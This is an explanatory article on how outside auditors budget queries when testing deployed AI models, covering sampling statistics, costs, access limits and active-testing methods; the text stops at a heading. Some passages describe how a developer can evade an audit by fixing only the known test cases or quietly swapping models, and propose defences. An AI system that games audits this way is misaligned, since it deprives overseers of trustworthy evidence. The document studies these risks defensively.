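# Allocating limited query budgets in third-party audits of deployed AI models

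## How outside auditors test a deployed model, and what limits them

A third-party audit of an AI model is an examination by people who neither built the model nor answer to the company that did. Auditors usually test a deployed model by sending it requests and studying its answers. A query is one request together with its answer. The query budget is the number of queries an auditor can make, given prices, deadlines and the developer's restrictions. This budget is much smaller than the traffic from real users, so the auditor has to draw conclusions about many millions of answers from a few hundred or a few thousand.

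Researchers disagree about how auditors should use a limited number of queries. Some draw a fixed random sample of requests. Others choose the test cases they expect to learn most from, look for failures where they expect them, keep testing until they have enough evidence, or estimate the chance of rare answers from the probabilities the model assigns to words. Some think auditors should demand deeper access to the model instead of negotiating over queries.

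### Who audits, and what they get to see

A few small organisations do most of the specialised work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private evaluators, and the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the public ones. It estimates that the dedicated workforce is probably only a few hundred people. METR has between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo has 15 to 20, while the UK institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Academics and interest groups have run their own audits for longer, usually without any arrangement with the developer.

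AISI, the British institute, argues that government evaluators can bring national-security expertise to the tests, and that governments need repeated tests to track how models' capabilities and safeguards change.

Nearly all of these people have black-box access, meaning they see the model's inputs and outputs but not its weights or internal activity. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators have the same public access as ordinary users, and only a few get early or privileged access. Those few depend on the developer's goodwill and work under confidential contracts that can determine what they test and what they may publish. People disagree about whether auditors should also see the weights or work inside the company.

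### One audit, from risk to report

Public reports of these audits are sparse and often leave out the method, so an invented case shows the steps better than a real one.

Suppose an evaluation company wants to know whether a general-purpose assistant gives dangerous advice about medicines. To measure this, the company counts an answer as a failure if it recommends a dose above the safe maximum for the person described. The company's staff can write the test requests themselves, collect them from forums where people ask about medicines, or, if the developer agrees, draw them from records of real conversations. The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs that the model receives from its real users, and an outsider usually has to guess what it is.

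A script then sends the requests through the model's API (application programming interface, which lets programs use the model). It stores each answer with the date, the settings and the name of the model version. The settings matter because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and an unsafe answer the next.

An audit needs a judge, the person or model that decides which answers are failures. A pharmacist would be reliable but slow. A second language model using written criteria can mark thousands of answers overnight, and a careful company would check some of its verdicts against the pharmacist's.

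The auditor then reports the findings. For the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion from a three-week evaluation over an API: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". How much this should reassure a reader depends on how many queries the auditor ran and how the auditor chose them.

Many audits aim to measure the failure rate, written *p*, which is the probability that a trial drawn from a stated distribution is a failure. A trial is one independent observation, so its outcome does not depend on how the other trials turned out. In the medicines audit, each query in a fresh conversation can be a trial. If a tester instead spends forty messages coaxing the model towards a bad answer, adapting each message to the last reply, all forty together are one trial. Counting them as forty trials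 would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

A judge can raise a false alarm by marking a harmless answer as a failure, or miss a failure by letting a harmful answer through. When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can greatly inflate the measured failure rate. If ten of 10,000 answers are dangerous, and a judge catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the auditor will count about 110 failures, eleven times the true number.

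A whole audit can also produce false negatives and false positives. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call it a false negative when evaluators miss a dangerous capability and a false positive when evaluators overestimate the danger. They expect more time and access to reduce both errors, since evaluators could then re-run doubtful tests and would know more about what they were testing.

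Confidence is a property of the auditor's procedure. If an auditor reports an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, the method used to calculate that bound would, over many repeated audits, give a figure at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. In any particular audit, the true rate may still be higher than the reported bound.

### What a query costs

Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, with separate prices for input and output. Hugging Face's April 2026 article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10 and $0.40. Newer models have replaced both, but these prices still give an idea of the range. At these prices, a 500-token question with a 500-token answer costs 4.5 cents with Opus and 0.025 cents with Flash.

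An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often with tools such as a web browser, and the auditor pays for every step. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, each a single attempt at one task. One pass through the GAIA benchmark cost as much as $2,829. The table shows the cost of one trial, calculated from Hugging Face's prices and totals, and how many trials $10,000 would buy.

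| Trial | Cost of one | Trials for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Short text query, Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.00025 | 40 million |
| Short text query, Claude Opus 4.1 | $0.045 | about 220,000 |
| Web task, SeeAct agent with GPT-5 Medium | $0.57 | about 17,500 |
| Agent run, average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard | $1.84 | about 5,400 |
| Web task, Browser-Use agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | $5.26 | about 1,900 |
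| Replication of a research paper, o1 agent, including the judge | $466 | 21 |

The two web agents attempted the same 300 tasks. The more expensive agent succeeded on 40% and the cheaper one on 42%, so much of the cost depends on the combination of model and surrounding software. However, an auditor cannot simply choose cheaper software if users get the more expensive version.

Judging also costs money. In the paper-replication test, grading one attempt costs about $66 with a small model and would cost about $830 with a stronger judge, roughly twice the cost of the attempt itself. Some spending is wasted, because errors in the test environment turned up in roughly 40% of runs on two of the leaderboard's benchmarks.

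Repeated runs multiply the cost of an audit. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a success rate of 60% on a single run can fall to 25% when the agent has to succeed in all eight runs of a task. Testing for that kind of unreliability with eight runs per task would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. The extra runs also don't substitute for new tasks, because repeating one task reveals very little about the others.

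Brundage and colleagues estimate that a whole engagement at their lowest level of assurance, lasting from several weeks to a few months, costs $300,000 to $600,000, though they stress that the estimate is very rough. The API bill for short text queries is minor by comparison, so an auditor of a chatbot will usually reach some other limit before running out of money, though an auditor of agents may well run out.

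### Deadlines, rate limits and a moving target

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. An appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate evaluation period for most serious risks and most methods. Charnock and colleagues include this figure in Access Level 1, the lowest of the three levels of access they propose. They treat it as the minimum time companies must give evaluators, which is firmer than the Code's wording.

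Even Access Level 1 gives auditors more access than a paying customer gets. It includes versions of the model from different points in training, a version without safety training, the model's written reasoning, and the ability to turn the safety filters on and off.

In practice, auditors get much less than twenty days. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues write that in one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. An auditor of a model already on sale can in principle keep testing for as long as the company sells it, but findings are much less useful once the company has replaced the version tested.

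Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for serious risks, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. They must supply enough computing power for repeated runs, and they may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without express permission. The Code also lists "large enough sample sizes" as one way to show that an evaluation is sound, but doesn't specify a number. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

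A rate limit caps how many requests a customer may send in a minute or a day. If the cap were 1,000 a day, an auditor could send 20,000 queries in twenty business days or 5,000 in five days, however much they were willing to pay. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits may prevent evaluators who have only the commercial product from ever reaching statistically significant results. Besides saving capacity, companies have a security motive for the caps. The Code's security appendix recommends limiting the rate of output to defend against theft of unreleased weights, while its appendix on evaluations mentions adjusting rate limits to bring out what a model can do. A company can satisfy both by giving vetted auditors a separate channel, but ordinary outsiders will not get one.

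Brundage and colleagues also list problems with running long tests over an API. Providers introduce new reasoning settings without warning, which breaks assumptions that used to hold. Some bugs appear only after hours of testing, and very large, slow models time out. An overloaded provider may quietly switch to a weaker model or a compressed copy of the same one. Updates in the middle of an evaluation invalidate earlier results, and outsiders have few ways to detect them. An auditor who unknowingly pools answers from two versions does not get a valid failure rate for either.

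Terms of use also limit auditors, because a tester who asks an assistant for working malware may be breaking them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want "safe harbours" to protect people who break the terms in good faith for security research. But a tester whom the company has agreed to leave alone cannot find out whether it would notice a harmful project that someone has split into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. Auditors therefore need ordinary accounts to test the company's controls, in addition to the high rate limits and freedom from interference they need to test the model itself.

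### What the Illinois audit law adds

An Illinois law signed by Governor JB Pritzker on July 6, 2026 will require the largest AI developers to retain an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

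The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to examine whether the developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks, followed it and met the related reporting duties. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for that job, including unredacted documents. The audit clause does not require anyone to test the model, so an audit may involve no queries. However, the same section of the Act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor might reasonably want to test a model before accepting what its developer has published about it. The number of queries that auditor could send would still depend on the contract.

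### Finding, estimating and certifying

An auditor can use a query budget for three different goals. The first is to find a failure, so that the developer can repair it or the public can see it. The second is to estimate the failure rate, for instance to compare two models. The third is to certify that the rate is below some limit, which a regulator or insurer would typically ask for. One set of queries does not serve all three goals, although people often speak of "testing the model" as if it did.

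Suppose that in the medicines audit, one dose question in a hundred concerns an infant, and the model gets a fifth of those wrong and all the others right. The true failure rate is then 0.2%, or one in 500. The auditor can run 300 queries and suspects, but is not sure, that the model makes more mistakes on questions about infants.

An auditor who just wants to find a failure should ask only about infants. The chance that the first twenty answers are all safe is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, about 1%, so the auditor will probably find a failure within minutes. A random sample of dose questions would work poorly for this purpose. Only about three in 300 would concern infants, and the chance of seeing no failure in the 300 is 0.998<sup>300</sup>, or 55%.

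Asking only infant questions would give a misleading estimate of the overall failure rate. The 300 questions would produce about 60 failures, a rate of 20%, which is a hundred times the rate for users in general. The auditor could correct the estimate by weighting it, but would need to know how common infant questions are and use some queries on other topics. A random sample is right on average without that information. However, its estimate is very coarse, because 300 queries can give a rate of 0%, 0.33% or 0.67% but nothing in between. To estimate the rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 7,700 random queries.

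Now suppose the auditor wants to certify that the failure rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1% or more, the chance that 300 random queries would all come back safe would be at most 0.99<sup>300</sup>, just under 5%. An auditor who sees no failures in 300 random queries can therefore certify the model at 95% confidence. In this example, that happens 55% of the time. The other 45% of the time, at least one failure turns up and the auditor needs more than 300 queries to certify the model, even though it meets the limit. The infant questions cannot support a certificate, because they leave 99% of what users ask untested.

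Two auditors with 300 queries each could test the same model in the same week and report very different results without either making a mistake. One could certify that fewer than 1% of the model's answers about doses are dangerous, while the other could publish sixty dangerous answers about infants.

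## The case for a fixed random sample

An auditor who wants to certify a model can follow a simple plan. Before sending any queries, the auditor writes down where they will come from, how many to send, what counts as a failure and who will judge. A computer picks the queries at random, and the auditor sends all of them, whatever the early answers look like. The report then needs only the number of queries sent and the number of failures found.

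A fixed random sample is a poor way to find failures, as the infant dose example showed. But anyone can check the resulting claim with a calculator, and neither the auditor nor the developer has much room to distort it.

### What zero failures prove

If the failure rate is *p*, a random query gets a safe response with probability 1 − *p*. The queries are independent, so all *n* get safe responses with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, in which case the audit misses the problem.

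To get an upper confidence bound after zero failures, the auditor looks for the rate *U* at which such a run of safe answers would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − *U*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *U* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

With 520 queries and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, extends this reasoning to audits that find failures. After one failure in 300 queries, the bound is 1.57%, because at that rate an auditor would see one failure or none only 5% of the time.

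When a sample contains no failures, the bound is close to 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Doctors call this shortcut the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised it in a medical journal in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, and advised using it for more than 30 patients. At 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%. At 520, the two differ by less than 0.01 percentage points.

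By the same formula, keeping the chance of missing every failure below 5% takes 299 queries if the failure rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1% and 29,956 if it is 0.01%. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per agent run, those samples would cost about $550, $5,500 and $55,000.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, states that the bound holds only if the auditor fixes the sample size before seeing any results and the trials are independent draws from one distribution. The bound does not give the probability that the model is safe, or guarantee that the next few thousand answers will contain no failures.

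The sample size should be fixed in advance because extending the sample after a failure makes the audit less reliable than its stated confidence. Suppose an auditor plans 300 queries to certify a failure rate below 1%, finds one failure, and continues to 473 because one failure in 473 would also give a bound below 1%. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass this two-stage audit 7.5% of the time, more than the 5% implied by the 95% confidence the auditor would still report. An auditor who expects an occasional failure should commit to 473 queries from the start and allow one failure. The medicines assistant, with its true rate of 0.2%, would then pass 76% of the time instead of 55%.

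### An upper bound is not a best guess

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits Hanley and Lippman-Hand's own example of a contrast agent that radiologists give to patients. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. A new one has caused none in 167 patients, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on its risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. Yet nothing suggests that the new agent is worse. The old one would also cause no reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time.

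Winkler and colleagues prefer to start with a probability distribution for the risk that reflects what doctors already know, then update it with the data from the 167 patients. With one plausible starting distribution, the expected risk is 0.022% and the 95% limit is 0.11%. These figures are much more useful than 1.8% to a doctor choosing between the two agents. However, the results depend heavily on the starting distribution. Even among distributions that statisticians use to express ignorance, the 95% limit ranged from nearly zero to 1.8% on the same data.

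In an audit, the developer and the regulator would have good reasons to start from different distributions. The plain bound spares them that argument.

A high figure can also be the less cautious choice. If an auditor tests the judge on safe answers, sees no false alarms, and uses the upper bound as the judge's false-alarm rate, the auditor will dismiss too many flagged answers as false alarms, and the model will look safer than it is. Winkler and colleagues met this problem when Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8% with the rule-of-three figure for false positives, and 5.3% with their best estimate.

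### How far zero failures should move a regulator

A zero-failure result may be only somewhat more likely from an acceptable model than from a dangerous one. A model with a failure rate of 1% would answer 299 queries without a failure 5% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.5% would do so 22% of the time. The result is therefore about 4.5 times as likely at the lower rate, which is much weaker evidence than readers might expect from the phrase "95% confidence".

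Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what follows from this comparison. Let *p* be the worrying failure rate and *rp* the acceptable one, so that *r* = 0.5 means half as many failures. The likelihood ratio of a zero-failure result is

Λ<sub>0</sub> = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]<sup>*n*</sup>

A regulator multiplies the odds that the model is the worse one by this ratio. With 520 queries and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, so a regulator who started at even odds ends with a 7% probability that the model is the worse one. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%.

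If the regulator requires a ratio of τ or lower, the auditor needs roughly −ln τ / [*p*(1 − *r*)] queries. An auditor who can afford at most *N* queries therefore cannot meet the requirement for any failure rate below about

*p*<sub>min</sub> = −ln τ / [*N*(1 − *r*)]

In Kaur's example, the auditor has 100,000 queries and only needs to halve the odds, which puts the boundary at 1.4 failures in 100,000. For an auditor with 20,000 queries who needs to cut the odds tenfold, the boundary would be about 23 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for rarer failures, people should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and base the case for safety on other evidence. The formula also covers adaptive campaigns, which can need far fewer trials if they reliably distinguish bad models from good ones.

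These figures depend heavily on the choice of *r* = 0.5. If the alternative were a model that never fails, the auditor would need half as many queries for the same ratio. To tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.9%, the auditor would need about five times as many queries as with *r* = 0.5.

Kaur derives τ from the harm that each of the two possible mistakes would do. Let *L* be the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from delaying a safe one. Releasing the model makes sense once the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1/*L*, so τ equals 1/*L* divided by the odds before the audit. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a delay needs τ = 0.01. That takes 915 queries at a failure rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. If the regulator had started at odds of one to ten, 458 queries would be enough at 1%.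 Unlike the plain bound, this method depends on the starting odds, and the developer and the regulator can disagree about those.

Kaur also compares a zero-failure result with an audit that finds exactly one failure. The two shift the odds by equal amounts when the worrying rate is about ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)], which is 0.13% for 520 queries and *r* = 0.5. Below that rate, one failure is the stronger evidence. At 0.1%, it multiplies the odds of the worse model by 1.54, while zero failures multiply them by 0.77. Zero failures are the stronger evidence above that 0.13% rate, and Kaur uses this to answer people who think benchmarks are nearly worthless.

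That reply is weaker than it sounds. If the worse model fails at a worrying rate of 1%, it should fail about five times in 520 queries and the better one two or three times, so a single failure also favours the better model. A single failure favours the worse model, but less strongly than zero failures favour the better one, only if the worse model's failure rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. These comparisons concern how often a model fails. If the question is whether it can produce a dangerous answer at all, one reproducible example is enough to show that it can, while hundreds of safe answers are only weak evidence that it can't.

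### Eight test suites at assumed failure rates

Kaur applied these calculations to eight public test suites, using the same assumed failure rates for each so that only suite size varied. The rates were based on published estimates: 8% for common harms, 2.5% for a middle group, 1% for frontier models and 0.3% for less common harms. The table covers the five suites that Kaur discusses by name, and some of its percentages are calculated from the formulas above.

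| Suite | Prompts | Upper bound after zero failures | Chance of missing a 1% rate | Chance of missing a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed at a rate of 1%. None has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%.

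The suites measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless, so a failure there is an unnecessary refusal. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur puts them on one scale because developers cite all of them to support the same kind of claim. The calculation treats the prompts as independent, although many are variants of one another, so the real chance of missing a problem is higher.

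The bound is also harder to apply to a published suite, because its authors chose the prompts rather than drawing them at random from a larger population. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider class of questions they are meant to represent. A bound from AdvBench applies to the wider class only if AdvBench resembles a random sample of it.

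Readers often cannot make these simple calculations because developers leave out the numbers. In a preliminary review of nine developers' reports, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials. In its report on Claude 2, for example, Anthropic counted four prompts out of 328 that drew a response worse than a standard refusal. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not state how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so the failure rate per response is unknown. According to ExecutiveGov, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation asks evaluators in draft guidance to report confidence intervals or standard errors with their scores.

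### Comparing two models takes far more queries

An auditor may want to know whether a new model fails less often than the old one. This is harder than bounding the rate of either, because chance affects both results and the difference between them may be small. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80% power, with a 5% risk of seeing an improvement where there is none, the number of queries per model is approximately

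*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% power. For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the formula gives 3,679 queries per model, which is Kaur's figure. If the auditor also wants to detect a change for the worse, the number rises to 4,670. The smaller comparison would take 7,358 agent runs across the two models and cost about $13,500. The 299 runs that can bound one model's failure rate at 1% would cost $550.

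None of the eight suites is close to large enough to reliably detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. XSTest's size gives 14.9% power, HarmBench's 18.7%, AdvBench's 22.6% and SafetyBench's 59.3%. A developer who made this improvement and tested both versions on AdvBench would fail to detect it more than three times in four. At a failure rate of 8%, half of the suites are large enough.

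*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three for comparisons can lead to incoherent assessments. If one model has no failures in 300 queries and another has none in 3,000, their upper bounds on the failure rate are 1% and 0.1%, but the tenfold difference comes entirely from the sample sizes.

### Why random samples are hard to manipulate

A developer who knows the test questions can pass by fixing only the answers to those questions. If a model fails on 1% of requests and the auditor announces 300 of them in advance, the developer needs to fix only about three answers. In a similar case outside language models, Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what came up, according to a Reuters report cited in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model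 Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026).

Godinot and colleagues study audits of automated yes/no decisions, in which the auditor compares how often two groups of people get a favourable answer. With 400 known test cases split evenly between the groups, a company can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. They propose that the company and the auditor first agree on a much larger set of cases. The company answers all of them and cryptographically commits to its answers. The auditor then retrieves a random sample of the answers, using a technique that hides the selection from the company.

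The company now has to make the whole set look fair. By the paper's formula, if the auditor secretly draws 400 cases from 2,000, changing about 220 answers is enough for the company to hide the same unfairness and pass 95% of the time. Fewer might work, but the company can no longer concentrate its changes on the cases the auditor will use. More changes are also easier to catch. In the paper's calculations for three datasets, an auditor who already knew the true answers to a few cases was often about twice as likely to detect the manipulation.

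Random selection also limits what the auditor can do. Godinot and colleagues point out that companies will accept a uniform sample more readily than a tailored one, which can look like an attempt to produce a particular result. If the auditor publishes the list of candidate requests and the random seed afterwards, anyone can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody picked the requests by hand.

### Are queries on harmless cases wasted?

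In the medicines audit, about 297 of the 300 random queries concern people for whom the model never makes a mistake. An auditor who suspected from the start that the model got infant doses wrong could reasonably resent having to run those 297 queries.

But the auditor learns that those queries were harmless only after sending them. Suppose the model also made mistakes with elderly kidney patients, and nobody had thought of that. A random sample would include such patients in proportion to their numbers, while a sample built around the auditor's suspicions might include none.

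There is also a mathematical argument that choosing queries cleverly may not help. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that shows the auditor one model and later switches to another that gives the same answers to the audited questions. The paper proves that if the company's type of model can produce any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions protects the auditor better than random sampling with the right share from each group, because one answer then reveals nothing about the others. The proof covers fairness measures for yes/no decisions and assumes the company is free to exploit every question the auditor did not ask. An honest developer's model is more regular. If it gets one infant dose wrong, it will probably get others wrong too, so an auditor can use one error to choose the next questions.

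Experiments on ordinary benchmarks also give random sampling some support. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested whether small subsets of a benchmark rank pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark. Carefully chosen subsets did better than random ones at very small sizes, such as ten questions. But to rank models of similar ability correctly at least 80% of the time, the subsets often needed as many as 250 questions, and at that size random subsets did about as well.

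Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared methods for estimating a model's full benchmark score from a subset of questions, using 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, random subsets misjudged the full score by an average of 3.5 percentage points, the best existing method by 3.2, and one elaborate method by 21. Random subsets occasionally produced much larger errors. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so an unusually easy subset raises nearly all their scores, and testing more models does not average out the error. Ling and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing many random subsets and keeping the one on which a few cheap models score closest to their average on a larger pool of questions. This lowered the average error on the text benchmarks to 2.9 points.

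These experiments concern average scores on tests where models get many questions wrong, which is where random sampling works best. If a model fails on one in 10,000 requests, a random sample of 300 will contain no failures 97% of the time, and the auditor can truthfully report an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. A regulator who worries about a failure rate of one in 10,000 will need about 30,000 random queries, or a good reason to focus on a particular kind of request.

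## The case for choosing the most informative test cases

An auditor who suspects that a model gets infant doses wrong can ask about infants more often than users do, then give those answers less weight when estimating the failure rate for all users. The estimate is right on average whether or not the suspicion is correct. It will usually be closer to the truth than one from a random sample of the same size if the suspicion is correct, but it may be further off if not.

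People who favour this approach choose cases by how much the answers should reduce the error of the estimate.

### Active testing, step by step

In *Active Testing* (2021), Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues developed the method that most later work builds on. The auditor starts with a pool of test cases, such as 10,000 questions about doses. Each case has a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on it. In an audit of failures, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe answer, so the average loss across the pool is its failure rate.

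A surrogate model, which takes less compute to run or train, predicts the loss for every case. The auditor turns these predictions into selection probabilities, so that a case with a predicted loss of 0.6 is six times as likely to be drawn as one with 0.1. After a computer draws a case, the auditor measures its true loss and can update the surrogate with the result before the next draw. The draw has to be random because if the auditor always took the case with the highest prediction, many others would have no chance of selection, and no weighting could correct for that.

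The plain average of the chosen cases would overstate the failure rate, because the auditor deliberately picked cases that looked bad. Kossen and colleagues correct this with a weighted average:

*R* = (1/*M*) × (*v*<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>*L*<sub>2</sub> + … + *v*<sub>M</sub>*L*<sub>M</sub>)

*v*<sub>m</sub> = 1 + [(*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)] × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*<sub>m</sub>) − 1]

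Here *N* is the number of cases in the pool and *M* is the number the auditor can test. *L*<sub>m</sub> is the loss of the *m*th case drawn, and *q*<sub>m</sub> is the probability of drawing it from the cases still available. At step *m*, *N* − *m* + 1 cases remain, so an equal-chance draw has *q*<sub>m</sub> = 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and a weight of exactly 1. Cases more likely to be drawn than that get weights below 1, and less likely cases get weights above 1. The fraction (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) adjusts for drawing each case at most once.

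### Two queries from a pool of five

Suppose the pool holds five dose questions, one about an infant and four about adults, and the auditor can send two. The model fails only on the infant question, so the true failure rate is 20%. The surrogate predicts a loss of 0.6 for the infant question and 0.1 for each of the others. The five predictions add up to 1, so they are also the selection probabilities for the first draw.

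If the infant question comes first, its weight is 1 + (3/4) × [1/(5 × 0.6) − 1] = 0.5. The second question then concerns an adult and has a loss of 0, so the estimate is 0.5/2, or 25%. If an adult question comes first, the infant question has a chance of 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, of coming second. Its weight is then 1/(4 × 2/3) = 0.375, and the estimate is 18.75%.

| First query | Second query | Probability | Estimated failure rate |
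|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | Adult | 60% | 25% |
| Adult | Infant | 26.7% | 18.75% |
| Adult | Adult | 13.3% | 0% |

The average of the three estimates, allowing for their probabilities, is exactly 20%. Without the weights, the auditor would report 50% whenever the infant question came up, and the average report would be 43%. A random sample of two questions is also right on average, but it can only give 0% or 50%. Its typical error (root mean square) is 24 percentage points, compared with 8 for active testing.

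If the surrogate is wrong and the model instead fails on one of the adult questions, the average estimate is still 20%. But 72% of the time the auditor misses the failure and reports 0%, and the rest of the time the auditor reports 50%, 87.5% or 112.5%. The typical error rises to 34 points, which is worse than random sampling. Kossen and colleagues write that the estimator is always unbiased, but its variance depends on how close the predicted losses are to the true ones.

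### Using the surrogate's predictions as the estimate

The auditor makes the first few draws before the surrogate has learned much, and the badly chosen weights from those draws stay in the total. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Active Surrogate Estimators* by dropping the weights. Their estimate is the average of the surrogate's predicted losses over the whole pool, including untested cases. The auditor uses the true labels only to improve the surrogate, and so picks the case where the surrogate has most to learn, with extra emphasis on cases where the loss may be high.

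This method was consistently more accurate than earlier ones in tests on image classifiers. It is also less sensitive to noisy labels, since no single odd label can get a huge weight. However, the estimate is only as accurate as the surrogate. If the surrogate in the five-case example had predicted 0.3 and 0.05 instead of 0.6 and 0.1, the selection probabilities and weighted estimates would have been the same, but the average prediction would have fallen from 20% to 10%. Kossen and colleagues accept weaker theoretical guarantees in return for better results from small samples.

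### Making the method cheap enough for language models

Both methods were built for people who can run a model as often as they like but have to pay an expert to label each case. An outside auditor may instead have free labels, for example from a table of maximum doses, but a limited number of queries. The standard version of active testing needs the audited model's output on every case in the pool, so it wouldn't save this auditor any queries.

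Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, removed this requirement and also reduced the computation needed. They make a surrogate by putting a few labelled examples into a language model's prompt, and they never retrain it. The surrogate can be much smaller than the target. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 worked for testing the 70-billion-parameter version. They also found that the surrogate's predictions alone are good enough for choosing cases, so the auditor needs to query the target only on the chosen ones.

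Active testing reduced the squared error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, across four text-classification datasets, several target models and budgets of up to 400 labels. Random sampling would need about 47% more labels to match it. Berrada and colleagues also tested the auditor's situation, where the labels are known and queries are scarce, and active testing beat random sampling on three datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth. These experiments measured loss from the probability the model assigned to the right label, which many commercial APIs do not return.

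Active testing did badly in one setting, where the larger Llama model served as both surrogate and target on a set of film reviews. Berrada and colleagues checked the 45 reviews with the highest losses and found that 75% had the wrong label, so the method had favored mislabeled cases. The same could happen in a failure audit with an unreliable judge, because a surrogate that learns from the judge's false alarms will select more cases that cause them. Removing the suspect reviews solved the problem, but an auditor who removes high-loss cases may also be removing real failures.

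Models that write free text are harder to test this way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted the weighted estimator to written answers and found that it did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The surrogate often gave a low selection probability to questions on which the target's answers were uncertain. When one of those questions was sampled, its large weight dominated the estimate.

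Liu and colleagues did better by sorting the questions into five groups by how much the surrogate's answers varied in meaning over ten attempts, then sampling at random within each group. This reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 28%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels chosen this way estimated GPT-5.4's score as accurately as 30 chosen at random. There was little room for further improvement. On one benchmark, their method cut the squared error by an average of 16%, compared with 17% for an allocation based on the true spread of losses in each group, which no auditor could know.

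### Many cheap verdicts and a few expert ones

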